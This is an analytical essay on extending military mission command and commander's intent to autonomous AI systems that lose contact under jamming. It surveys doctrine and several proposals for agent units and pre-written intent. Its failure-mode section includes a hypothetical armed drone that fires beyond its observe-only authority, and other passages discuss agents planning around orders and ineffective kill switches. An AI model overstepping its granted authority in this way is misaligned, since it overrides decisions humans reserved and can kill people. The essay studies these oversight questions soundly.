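# Commander's intent as a model for autonomous AI cut off from its commanders

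## What mission command is and what it would mean for an AI to follow it

In mission command, a superior states what a force is to achieve and why, and the subordinate decides how. Western armies teach it because orders go out of date. The enemy moves, a road turns out to be impassable, the radio fails, and the lieutenant on the spot knows more than the general who approved the plan. Some officers and researchers now want to extend it to autonomous AI, meaning software and machines that choose their own actions for long stretches. They are mainly interested in machines working where an enemy can jam the link to the people in charge.

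The standard example of a unit cut off from its commanders comes from Sicily. On the night of 9 July 1943, some 3,400 American paratroopers set out to form a buffer ahead of the army's beach landing, but winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. According to an account reprinted in the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), small groups of men separated from their units cut communications lines, set up roadblocks and attacked enemy positions they came across. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. The men's orders no longer fitted the situation, but they could still act on the purpose of those orders, which was to shield the landing. The Army took the story from a popular military website and uses it to teach a lesson, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often such initiative works.

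A machine could face a similar situation. Suppose a brigade has supply trucks on the west bank of a river and plans to bring them back over a bridge before dawn. It sends a reconnaissance drone to circle above the road to the bridge and radio a warning if enemy armour comes down it. At two in the morning, jamming cuts the radio link. At three, a line of vehicles appears, leaves the road and heads across country towards a ford six kilometres to the north, well outside the drone's assigned area. The drone could keep circling as ordered, follow the vehicles, or fly home early with its recordings. It could also fall back on its lost-link rule, a preset instruction, such as return, wait, stop or continue, for when a machine loses contact with its operator. A good lieutenant in a scout car would probably drive home with the news. Writers on the subject disagree about whether to build a drone that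 would do the same.

### Mission command and the commander's intent

The 2019 edition of the U.S. Army manual ADP 6-0 defines mission command as a way of running operations that gives subordinates the power to make decisions and act on them locally, as far as is "appropriate to the situation". Commanders choose how tightly to control a subordinate in each operation and in each phase of it. An air assault, where many units must arrive together, calls for tight control, and a pursuit for much less. The Army tells commanders to weigh, among other things, the subordinate's training, the level of trust and the legal or ethical ambiguity of the task. So a commander could control a machine very tightly and still be practising mission command as the Army describes it.

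Before 2019, the U.S. Army used "mission command" to mean a philosophy, a function and a system. Colonel Rich Creed, the head of the Army's doctrine office, said in the August 2019 announcement *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that soldiers and senior leaders had seen a need to bring out what was distinctive in the Army's approach. The proposals for AI concern the philosophy.

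Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. Commanders write it themselves, and it is meant to let subordinates act without further orders "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". In the U.S. Army, it may have three parts. The purpose gives the wider reason for the operation, beyond the "why" already in the mission statement. The key tasks are those the force as a whole must carry out, whichever unit does them, such as holding a piece of ground. The end state describes the conditions the commander wants for friendly troops, the enemy, the terrain and civilians when the operation ends. The intent should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember, and the Army prefers commanders to deliver it face to face, where people can ask what it means.

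In the Australian Defence Force's 2024 doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the commander's intent covers "purpose, method and end state" and often constraints, assumptions and resources too. Including method is slightly odd in a philosophy whose central principle is "what not how". The difference from the American version is smaller than it looks, since American subordinates also learn from the intent which constraints apply. Still, a machine working from the Australian version would have more of the commander's thinking to go on, so it would have less to work out for itself.

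The U.S. Army prints an exchange of letters from the American Civil War as a model of the method. On 4 April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman, telling him to break up Joseph Johnston's army, get as far as he could into enemy country and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant did not set a plan of campaign and would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but he asked to see Sherman's plan. Sherman sent one six days later. He restated the aim in his own words and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Soldiers today would call the reply a back-brief, in which a subordinate tells the commander, before acting, how he or she understands the task and plans to do it. It gave Grant a chance to catch a misunderstanding while the two could still exchange letters.

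In return, the subordinate must exercise disciplined initiative, which means acting without orders to serve the commander's intent, within the limits the commander set. The U.S. Army expects subordinates to follow the plan until they see that it no longer suits the situation. If time allows, they report the change and recommend a course of action. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity will pass before an answer comes, they must depart from their orders. They first consider whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent and whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. If they are unsure whether to call or act, they should act, provided they can do so within the intent, and report afterwards when able.

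This is a duty, and it strongly favors action. Under the Army's 1941 field regulations, inaction warranted "more severe censure" than an error of judgment. An army has obvious reasons to want that bias in its officers, but it is much less clear whether anyone should want it in an armed machine.

According to the U.S. Army, mission command began in Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussians at Jena in 1806, reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau looked for a way to command large armies over ground too large for any one general to see. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, developed the solution into *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", in which a commander gives a subordinate a goal, resources and a time frame, and expects him to adapt even if that means breaking earlier instructions. Prussia tried the method in three wars between 1864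 and 1871, and the German drill regulations of 1888 codified it. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) traces a less direct American lineage through Civil War leaders, later generals who studied how outnumbered German forces had fought on the Eastern Front, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control could not keep pace. NATO and most English-speaking armies now say they follow mission command, though Hepworth and colleagues cite research that found considerable differences in how they practise it.

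### The seven principles, and a machine measured against them

The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command. Hepworth and colleagues list them alongside those of NATO and the forces of four other countries, and add verdicts from a 2020 work by Bunker on whether a machine could meet each one.

| Principle | What the U.S. Army means by it | Could a machine meet it? (Bunker's verdict) |
|---|---|---|
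| Competence | Commanders and subordinates can perform their tasks to standard | Yes |
| Mutual trust | Each side is confident it can rely on the other, usually after shared experience | No |
| Shared understanding | Both have a common picture of the situation, the purpose and the problem | Yes and no |
| Commander's intent | The commander states the purpose and end state clearly and briefly | Yes and no |
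| Mission orders | Orders give the result to attain and leave out the method | Yes and no |
| Disciplined initiative | Subordinates act within the intent when orders no longer fit | Yes and no |
| Risk acceptance | Commanders and subordinates take estimated risks knowingly and avoid gambles | Yes |

"Yes and no" here means that the answer depends on context. A simple task translates fairly easily into orders for a machine, while a broad mission full of implied tasks may not. Bunker was writing before language models could work from a long order in plain English, so I would not rely on the verdicts about understanding and orders today. The "no" on trust holds up better because it did not depend on the machine's skill. The Army's principle requires mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues observe that a commander can come to have confidence in a machine's behaviour but the machine does not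 return it.

Jensen and Kwon sketch how a soldier might give commander's intent to an autonomous swarm. The soldier states the objective, the wider purpose, and any limitations and preferences, and the software could reply with an estimate of how likely the mission is to succeed given the unit's current readiness. For this to work, they say, soldier and software must share a set of reference points. Officers learn these over years of map exercises, wargames and visits to old battlefields, and sharing them lets a commander convey intent in a short paragraph. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record these reference points as machine-readable data.

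The condition is demanding. The software's estimate of its chances of success resembles a back-brief, but it could be accurate even if the software has misunderstood the task. Sherman's letter was useful to Grant because it showed what Sherman thought success was.

### A sample statement of intent

Suppose that the brigade commander in the river example had written the following.

> Purpose: to get our supply trucks back across the river before enemy armour can cut them off. Key tasks: find any armour moving towards the river; report it to brigade headquarters in time to act; avoid showing the enemy that we are watching. End state: by 0600 the trucks are on the east bank, we know where the armour is, and the bridge is still standing.

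The commander's intent settles several questions that the drone's bare order (circle above the road, radio a warning) left open. Watching the road is only a means, so armour heading for the ford matters as much as armour on the road. A warning that arrives after six o'clock is worth little, however good the pictures. The drone can deliver the warning by radio or by carrying it home. Nobody should destroy the bridge to delay the enemy.

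It leaves at least as much open. The vehicles at three in the morning might be tanks or lorries, and the commander has not said how sure the drone should be before it leaves its post. Flying home by the fast route may expose it to the enemy, so the second and third key tasks may conflict, and the paragraph does not rank them. The commander also did not say whether the drone may leave its assigned area. A second drone may already be watching the ford, or another unit may have reserved that airspace for artillery. The commander would have answers to all of these, most of them obvious to anyone who had sat through the planning. A machine out of contact has to act instead on inferred intent, which is what an agent concludes its principal wants in a situation the orders did not cover. The principal is the person or body the agent acts for, here the brigade commander.

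### Intent alignment

The AI research term "intent alignment" does not settle what it would mean for an AI to follow a commander's intent, because "intent" in that term refers to what the AI is trying to do, not to what the commander wants. In a 2018 essay, *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, Paul Christiano called an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Others now call this property intent alignment, and an AI can have it even if it fails to do what the person wants.

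Christiano meant his definition to describe motives, and he deliberately left out knowledge and ability. In one of his examples, an AI goes to buy apples because it thinks its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. He counts that AI as aligned because it is trying to do what the user wants, even though it has the facts wrong.

Even if engineers solved alignment completely, in Christiano's sense, the drone at the river would still have to decide whether those vehicles were tanks and which of two key tasks the commander cared about more. It could decide wrongly while trying its best, as loyal officers often do. Evidence that an AI has good motives would therefore be valuable, but it cannot by itself show that the AI is safe to leave alone with a paragraph stating the commander's intent. Mission command has never relied on motives alone either, and the Army's list includes competence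 and shared understanding because a willing subordinate without them is dangerous.

### Three ways of failing the commander

The first failure is misread intent, in which the agent is wrong about what the commander wants. Suppose the commander wants a warning, but the drone takes "find any armour" to be its main purpose. It follows the vehicles for three hours, records every one of them and lands at six with excellent pictures, having sent no warning. The trucks are still on the west bank, and the enemy holds the far end of the bridge.

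An agent overreaches when it exceeds its authority to serve the purpose as it sees it. For example, an armed version of the same drone has permission only to observe. It correctly works out that the trucks need another hour, and it destroys the lead vehicle at the ford to give them that time. The drone understands the purpose, but the commander had reserved the decision to fire for a human, perhaps because refugees were using the same ford.

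Drift is a failure in which the agent's actions stop serving the purpose over time, because the agent's aim shifts or because the purpose changes without the agent knowing. Suppose the trucks get across early, at half past three. The commander now wants the enemy to keep believing that the trucks are still on the west bank, and so wants nothing in the air that might suggest otherwise. No message can reach the drone, so it races home low over the enemy column with a warning that nobody needs any more, and gives the deception away. On a longer mission, the agent's aim can shift while the purpose stays the same, for example if a machine replans each day from its own summary of the day before and the summaries gradually stop mentioning the trucks.

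Alignment itself breaks down only when the agent's own aim shifts. A drone that misreads its commander may be intent-aligned throughout, and so may one that keeps serving a purpose the commander has since dropped. An AI that overreaches may sincerely believe that its principal would approve, but if the principal cared about the limit as well as the goal, the AI has misread part of what the principal wanted.

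The way armies write intent also has a weakness. In the U.S. Army, the commander's intent both supplies the aim and defines the limits within which subordinates may exercise initiative, so an agent that interprets the aim too broadly also loosens its own limits. Rules of engagement, the law of war and years of habit also constrain human subordinates, while a machine has whatever equivalents its designers and commanders have given it.

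### Denied communications

A working radio would solve most of these problems, because the drone could ask about the ford and the commander could call off the warning. The proposals for AI matter most under denied communications, when an enemy or the environment stops messages between a unit or machine and its commander. Jamming is the usual military cause, but hills, deep water and a wrecked relay station have the same effect. Denial can also be partial, with messages arriving late or only occasionally.

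Even before armies had useful radios, they knew that units could be cut off from their commanders. The U.S. Army's 1905 field regulations told officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, and to "leave open the means to be employed". If anything, militaries expect communications failures more now. Losey (2023), in *Military must train to fight when communications break down*, quoted Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who wanted planners to assume that "in places, our communications are going to break and fail". The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* says commanders should train airmen to carry out missions when "isolated from higher-level decision makers".

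The point applies even more strongly to machines, because an operator who steers a vehicle remotely needs a constant, high-capacity link, which an enemy can attack. Hepworth and colleagues argue that delegating decisions to the machine makes the whole system more resilient. This must be right in one sense, since a drone that can navigate and plan by itself keeps working when it loses the signal. But that is only an advantage if the drone keeps doing what the commander wants, and the same jamming that makes autonomy attractive also prevents the commander from checking.

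When communications are denied, the machine cannot ask for clarification, and the commander cannot correct or cancel its orders. Silence is also hard to interpret. The orders may still stand, headquarters may be trying to withdraw them, or headquarters may no longer exist.

### Three views and five disagreements

Some writers argue that officers should command AI agents as subordinates. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) describes running dozens of software agents on hardware in his basement, where they hunt for underpriced computer parts within his stated intent even when he is unreachable. He wants the Pentagon to organise its agents under human commanders who own every authority and every risk. Hepworth and colleagues reach a similar position from doctrine, arguing that commanders pass authority to the machine through their intent. Lacey (2026) goes much further in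 *Humanity's Last Order*. He expects defeat for any military that insists on keeping humans "in the loop" (approving each action) or even "on the loop" (supervising, with the power to step in). His argument is about speed, so it would apply even where the radios work, but he says it depends on the arrival of AI that matches people at every cognitive task.

A more cautious view is that people should write out the intent before the mission, in enough detail that the machine has little left to infer. The best-known version is Devitt's 2023 proposal for advance control directives, which Hepworth and colleagues summarise. These directives set out bounded actions that a system may take across a range of scenarios. They are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients decide on their medical treatment ahead of time.

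The remaining view is that a machine must keep its link to a human or stop. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, argues for keeping a human on the loop and holds that this preference is more than normative. Pentagon weapons policy already calls for human judgment over the use of force.

The three camps give different answers to five questions:

1. Do machines misread intent more often than officers do?
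2. Does acting on intent lead machines to exceed their authority?
3. Does a machine's initiative drift from its purpose over a long mission?
4. What should a machine do when contact is lost?
5. Can testing replace the trust and accountability that hold between a commander and a human subordinate?

The first three are largely matters of fact, and a person who changed their mind about them might well change sides. The fourth depends partly on the job, since a drone that stops in mid-air faces different risks from a supply vehicle that stops on a road. The fifth is the hardest to settle by experiment. Tests can show how often a machine gets things right, but however well it scores, a commander who delegates authority remains answerable for what the subordinate does with it.

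## The view that AI agents should be commanded like subordinates

A commander who sends a company over a ridge gives up control of what it does there but remains responsible for the result. Supporters of commanding AI agents as subordinates think this arrangement suits machines better than the constant supervision that most participants in the debate over autonomous weapons have called for. Armed forces already have the orders, training and law to make it work with people, and it still works when an enemy jams communications.

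### From human control to human command

This view is mainly a criticism of "meaningful human control", a phrase that came into use because people feared weapons that could roam a wide area unsupervised for long periods. Hepworth and colleagues take it to mean that a human operator directly oversees what a system does and can step in. There is no agreed exact definition, but they find four elements common to the existing ones. The operator must have the training and information to make sound decisions about the weapon. The operator must also be able to redirect it, shut it down or call it off a target, with enough time to understand the situation first. Engineers must have tested the system until it behaves predictably, and there must be a framework for holding people accountable for it from first concept to scrapping.

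Training, testing and accountability would still be possible if the radio were jammed, since they happen before or after the mission, but commanders would lose the power to step in. A rule that requires constant access also makes the link a more valuable target for the enemy. Once the link fails, the force must either stop or break the rule.

The need for speed causes similar trouble even when the radios work. Armed forces want autonomy partly so that they can sense, decide and act faster than an opponent. If a person must read the data and approve every decision, the machine can act no faster than that person. Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict them until the benefit of autonomy is gone. Waiting for approval seems reasonable for some decisions, such as whether to destroy a bridge, but it is less practical when a machine is under attack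 by a swarm of drones.

They also argue that "control" misdescribes how armed forces work. In Australian doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over part of what a subordinate organisation does. They say a chain of human decisions leads to the deployment of any autonomous system, so somebody is always responsible for it.

### How authority passes through intent

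Hepworth and colleagues call their alternative "meaningful human command". They take the term from Devitt but use it differently. In their version, the commander delegates authority to a machine through intent, as commanders do with people under mission command, and sets how much risk the machine may take.

The commander and the machine must first talk at length. The commander states the intent, the machine offers several ways of carrying it out with the risks of each, and the commander chooses one and says which events should make the machine report or ask. The machine then gives a back-brief. In the paper's invented example, a driverless vehicle does all this before it carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The most important exchange takes place before the machine leaves, which is why a proposal partly motivated by jamming can still list "communication, communication, and communication"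 among its requirements.

The machine also needs the intent in a form it can process. The paper cites two research projects from 2022: Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary for describing missions, roles and constraints to teams of people and machines, and JSwarm, a compact language for guiding swarms, modelled on the Aboriginal Australian language Jingulu. A commander today could brief a language model in English, but formal languages still have the advantage that an engineer can look up whether the machine has recorded the ban on opening fire.

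A machine that has a sub-mission can split it into parts and delegate those to other machines. The drone at the river could keep watching the road, send a second drone to the ford and use a third to carry its recordings home. Jamming makes delegation more useful, because machines a few hundred metres apart may still reach each other when none can reach headquarters.

It also means machines start writing orders. The brigade commander wanted to keep the enemy from knowing it was being watched. If the first drone tells the second only to find the armour and report it, the second can follow its orders perfectly and still reveal the surveillance. Human company commanders also leave things out of orders, which is one reason the U.S. Army wants soldiers two levels down to know the original intent. Designers could do the same for drones by attaching the commander's own intent paragraph, unedited,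 to every sub-mission.

Hepworth and colleagues accept that commanders cannot always predict what an autonomous machine will do. They would instead shape how it decides by building in constraints and preferences that match the ethical, legal and doctrinal considerations a commander works under. Commanders would train with the machines long enough to learn their limits. Each machine would also hold an equivalent of rank, which would show what missions it is fit for, what information it should receive and how much initiative it may take.

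Giving an AI agent a rank may encourage soldiers to mistake its behavior for affection or loyalty. The paper itself raises this concern with a hypothetical supply vehicle that always trails the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its designers set its rewards. The soldiers take this for affection and start treating the vehicle like the platoon's dog. This case is harmless, but a soldier who believes a machine is loyal may trust it with more than its testing supports.

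### Nichols's case for agents as subordinates

Nichols, a U.S. Air Force major and cyber officer writing in a personal capacity, starts from software and reaches the same view. He defines an agent as an AI model plus "scaffolding", meaning the tools, memory and planning loops that let it act. Agents become a unit, he says, when they are placed under a human commander with a mission and an intent.

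Nichols objects to the Pentagon's habit of telling its staff to "use" AI, because people use tools but command subordinates. A national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that these systems "respect the chain of command". Nichols replies that respect requires discretion, meaning the ability to choose whether to follow a rule, and that no tool has it. This argument relies heavily on the word "respect", and the drafters may have meant only that the systems should comply, much as an engineer might say that a program respects a memory limit. A better argument is that an agent that can plan its way around an obstacle might also plan its way around an order, and a commander should prepare for that whatever the agent is called. Nichols does not insist on the label. He notes that the Army classes its mine-detection dogs as a tool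 but still gives dog teams missions and tracks their readiness.

Nichols judges a subordinate by whether it carries out the commander's intent when cut off, a test he takes from a 2012 paper by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer. Commanders come to trust agents by watching them do this, but they first need to know what the agents are good at. For that, Nichols uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete in about half of its attempts, based on how long the tasks take a human. That length rose from four minutes in 2023 to more than 16 hours by August 2026.

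He thinks the headline figure is a poor guide to how well an agent will do a particular job. In METR's results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. So he wants the services to certify agents task by task, as they do with human units.

The argument with the largest practical consequences concerns where the model runs. If a unit's agents depend on a company's servers, jamming that cuts them off from their commander may also cut them off from the model that does their reasoning. Nichols calls this "remote cognition". A military data centre helps little if the unit cannot reach it, and it is also a large target. Political decisions can also cut off access, as happened this year when the government ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models. Agents on a vendor's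 servers also answer to both the unit and the vendor, "but only one can be the commander".

He therefore favours smaller models with open weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), which a unit can inspect and run on its own hardware. Some can run without graphics cards, though slowly. An enemy who captures one at the front gains very little because it is already freely available, whereas a proprietary model would give them a new capability, possibly with American tactics encoded in it.

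Nichols grants that more computing power improves performance, though he argues that the biggest model is not always the best for a mission. An agent cut off at the front would often run a smaller, weaker model than the agents at headquarters, and it would have to infer more than they do because it could not ask. A commander who has come to trust the large model should not assume that the small one will interpret an order as well.

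The commander owns the risk of all this, including tasks that agents write for other agents. Nichols says the aim is "to make sure no human can hide behind what their agents did". He admits that the burden is heavier than with people, because one soldier's lapse does not spread to a thousand others, while a thousand agents may run on the same weights and can fail together through the same flaw. Shared weights also have an advantage, since a flaw found in one copy is known to be in all of them.

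### The pilot units

Nichols wants the Pentagon to start with about half a dozen officers who understand both mission command and AI agents. Each would run a unit on real missions for a year, with ten humans and with agents doing everything else. The humans would be a commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical officer who certifies the models, a lawyer who shapes authorities and limits before each mission, and five noncommissioned officers who turn the commander's intent into standards and see the mission through.

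The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations, then move on to other work that does not use physical force. He would "hold the line before kinetic force", and he is even warier of a British officer's suggestion that an army might promote a robot to corporal and put humans under it. Future officers may share his caution. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which American military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed machines than in one where a machine directed humans.

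Each unit would keep records of its model versions, its mission orders, the tasks its agents issued and every human intervention. The Pentagon would assess what the units cost and how they coped with communications failures. It would also count its agents as it counts other forces, recording who has authority over them, which missions they are certified for, and how many more agents they have created.

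These records would be much better evidence than anything Nichols can offer now. The worst his basement agents can do is lose his money, and he says that nobody audits him. A year of intelligence work could show how often agents misread an order or exceed their authority, but it would show much less about whether to let the drone at the ford open fire, and he does not claim otherwise. His plan also specifies more in advance than his talk of initiative suggests, since he expects orders to set abort criteria and escalation thresholds before the agents start.

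### The proposed commands for autonomous forces

Congress and the Pentagon each have a plan for a new headquarters for autonomous forces, and Nichols takes the Senate's as a sign that Congress is moving toward his view. Under section 917 of the annual defence policy bill, as printed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the president "may establish" a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Its commander would train forces, develop doctrine, set technical standards, test systems and buy limited quantities of equipment. The commander could not take operational control of forces in another command's area unless that command's head handed it over or the defence secretary ordered it. According to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee, the bill would also write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law, with standards for human judgment and requirements for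 testing.

Some supporters of drones oppose the bill. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) quotes a retired general, David Deptula, who warns that a separate command would cut these systems off from "the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight". A supporter of mission command ought to take that seriously, because intent comes from whoever is running the operation, and a machine that one headquarters trains and another sends into battle could end up with two principals. The limit on operational control answers part of the worry. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July for unrelated reasons, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*.

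The Pentagon's plan is further along. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities" and a target date of 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that an interim team called Project Agincourt would prepare for it. Two weeks later Hegseth said that each service would set up its own component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

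Vincent (2026) obtained a Pentagon memo of 30 November and reported its deadlines in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team is to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, and the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command of this kind needs authorisation in law. If Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

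Money is another obstacle. The start-up funds are to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, that the bill's passage was in doubt. Senate majority leader John Thune has called it an "open question" whether Republicans have the votes for what appears to be the same package, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*.

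Neither plan commits anyone to treating machines as subordinates. The November memo calls for building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems in large numbers, which the Pentagon could do with an operator controlling each one. The Senate's version also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, one of the areas where Nichols wants to begin, so he asks the Pentagon to include those agents anyway. Either command could still matter to the argument later. The Senate's would write doctrine and judge whether systems are fit for operations, and its staff would have to decide what a machine must be shown to do before a commander may rely on it.

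### What the view has to assume

The view depends on machines being able to infer intent, and its supporters have little direct evidence that they can. Hepworth and colleagues change Bunker's "yes and no" on intent and initiative to "yes", citing recent advances in AI and a fictional mission in which the vehicle behaves well. They also concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only by asking people how well they understand the machine. Nobody has settled how to define or measure the machine's understanding of people. Nichols says he knows that agents can receive intent because he failed at giving it, refined it and eventually learned. Commanders often judge a new lieutenant on little more than that. But "buy underpriced parts before the scalpers do" is an easy purpose to state, and anyone can tell at once from the price whether the agent has understood it.

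The machine must also depart from the plan when it should and stay within its limits even when breaking them would help. Nichols puts some of the restraint outside the agent, in guardrails, kill switches and limits on its tools. A kill switch that a distant operator has to press is useless under jamming. Tool limits still work, since a drone without a weapon cannot fire one, but only if people set them up correctly. Nichols mentions three Anthropic evaluations that caused real-world incidents because a misconfiguration gave the models internet access, although the models had been told they had none.

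Finally, a machine's past record has to help predict how it will perform on its next mission. METR's results are a problem for Nichols here, because if a model can solve a 30-hour task and fail a ten-second one, its successes are a weak guide to where it will fail. Certifying agents task by task helps only with the tasks on the list, and commanders give intent because situations will arise that nobody listed. If they could certify an agent for every situation, they could also write its orders in advance. Armies already test lieutenants on a few dozen exercises and then send them into situations that no exercise covered. They do so because they have long experience of how people's judgment carries over from one situation to another, but they have very little such experience with machines.

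## The view that intent should be written out before the mission

A commander who doubts that a machine can infer the purpose of its orders can write out the intent before the mission, so that the machine has less to infer. Several writers propose this for machines that may lose contact. They differ on how much to write, from a short list of tasks to an intent of tens of thousands of pages.

All of them want people to do the hard thinking before the mission, when they have time and a staff to consult. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, reports that Ukrainian operators already routinely launch drones knowing that they will lose the link within minutes, and then depend on whatever they programmed beforehand. The essay advises commanders to specify what success looks like, which actions a machine may and may not take, and what it should do in conditions they did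 not foresee. For the last of these, a commander can write a blanket default, such as flying home, but a more helpful instruction requires some idea of what the conditions will be.

### Key tasks for a jammed drone

The most modest proposal is in *Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Corbett, an Army intelligence officer, proposes loading one part of the commander's intent, the key tasks, into a drone as fallback instructions for when it loses contact with its operator. These would be a richer version of the lost-link rules that fielded drones already carry.

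In his example, a ground unit has to find certain enemy systems and pass their positions to the artillery. Before launch, each drone receives a list of those systems, ranked by importance, and a set of areas where the unit expects to find them. Jamming soon cuts the drones off from their operators, so they revert to their key tasks and fly to the areas in a preset order. At each area, onboard software scans the camera's video for objects on the list. If it finds a match, it estimates the drone's position, using motion sensors and a map of the surroundings if GPS has failed too, and calculates a grid coordinate for the target. The drone then flies back towards where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until the link returns. It sends the coordinate, and the operator either repeats the intent or gives it a new one.

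The drone uses very little of the commander's intent. It needs a list of objects, a list of places and a way home, but not the reason the unit wants those targets destroyed or a description of how the operation should end. Corbett picks out key tasks because, of all the parts of intent, they translate most easily into machine inputs, and some of them do. Of the three in the river example, "find any armour moving towards the river" would suit his method well. "In time to act" would not, because no camera can detect it, and neither would the instruction to avoid showing the enemy that anyone is watching.

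Even so, Corbett's drone might do fairly well at the river. It would carry its warning home, as a good lieutenant would, though without understanding why the warning mattered. It would have more trouble choosing between its own tasks. Suppose it finds a low-ranked target in the first of five areas. If it turns back at once to report the target, it leaves four areas unsearched. If it continues, the enemy may shoot it down before it can report. The right choice depends on what the artillery is trying to achieve, so a ranked list of targets is not enough to decide it.

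Corbett acknowledges that although the underlying technology exists, no single military system has all of it, and few researchers have worked on turning written military intent into tasks a machine can read. His drone never fires, but he also acknowledges that other units would probably act on its coordinates with lethal force. A false match could therefore still kill people, though the operator would have a chance to question it.

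### Advance control directives

In a 2023 chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes writing down much more. Her main concern is that some autonomous systems, such as cyber defences, act too fast for a person to follow, while others, such as underwater surveillance craft, do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. She asks whether a person could make the decisions in advance and still be responsible for what happens.

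Her answer is the advance control directive, modelled on the care directives patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding. It would apply when nobody can reach the machine. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would run fast systems slowly and slow systems quickly so that people could judge each decision at a human pace. In the field, the machine would compare its situation with the scenarios in the directive, carry out the action the commander had authorised for the closest one, and keep a record to hand over when contact returned.

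Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, including the machine's capabilities, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may perform, the legal framework, and who is responsible for what. They also include the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, which Corbett's lists leave out. At the river, such a directive could record that the brigade is willing to lose a drone to get the warning through.

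Much of the benefit would come from the planning. Someone would probably ask what the drone should do if the armour made for the ford, and the commander could answer before the mission. Devitt wants planners to consider failures to act as well. One of her examples is an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat full of civilians and could help only by giving away its position.

She also acknowledges "a wealth of evidence" that advance care directives, which she uses as her model, fail to produce the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and conversations held beforehand rarely go into enough detail to cover what happens. She replies that machines differ from people because designers can limit what machines do, and because a machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

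The first half of that reply is stronger than the second. If a machine can do only a few things, planners have fewer cases to consider. But the care directives in her account fail mostly because the situation changes, and following an outdated plan faithfully doesn't solve that problem. A relative or doctor also reads the patient's directive at the bedside and can consider what the patient would have wanted in circumstances it does not mention, a safeguard that a jammed drone lacks.

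### Synthesized Command and Control

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a Breaking Defense article, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the National Defense University want to build intent into the software itself. They think that asking a human to approve each strike involves the human too late, because algorithms may already have moved forces and ranked targets, leaving few options. They would have people set constraints and weights beforehand to shape the whole process.

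Constraints and weights are familiar engineering tools. A constraint rules out an action, and a weight sets how much one aim counts against another. The brigade commander at the river never ranked a fast warning against staying hidden, and a designer who had to assign weights would have to ask which mattered more. Under the proposal, officers would answer for how they configured a system as well as for the orders they gave it.

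Annett and Giordano describe an agent's behaviour mathematically as a frequency spectrum, A(f). Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, and high frequencies for quick reactions to events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens different parts of the spectrum, much as stereo controls turn the treble up or down. The result, S(f), is the system's actual behaviour. In signal processing, S would normally be the product of W and A.

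For now this is a metaphor. The article gives no way to measure the frequency of a decision or to turn a sentence of intent into a value of W. It also uses S(f) inconsistently, for the system's realised behaviour in the text and for "supervisory constraints" in the diagram's caption. A more serious problem is that a filter that sorts behaviour by speed cannot permit dodging a missile and forbid firing on a column of refugees, since both may take a fraction of a second. An explicit ban on firing at civilians could separate the two, but then the spectrum adds nothing. Annett and Giordano say they are now developing the model with fuzzy logic, which lets a condition hold to a degree, and that may eventually supply some of the missing detail.

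### Lacey's last order

Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects AI to fight too fast for anyone to step in, so the commander's intent would become the war plan, "likely tens of thousands of pages long". Feeding it into the system would be the commander's first and last order to it. Teams of people and AI would draft the plan over thousands of simulations and keep revising it until war broke out.

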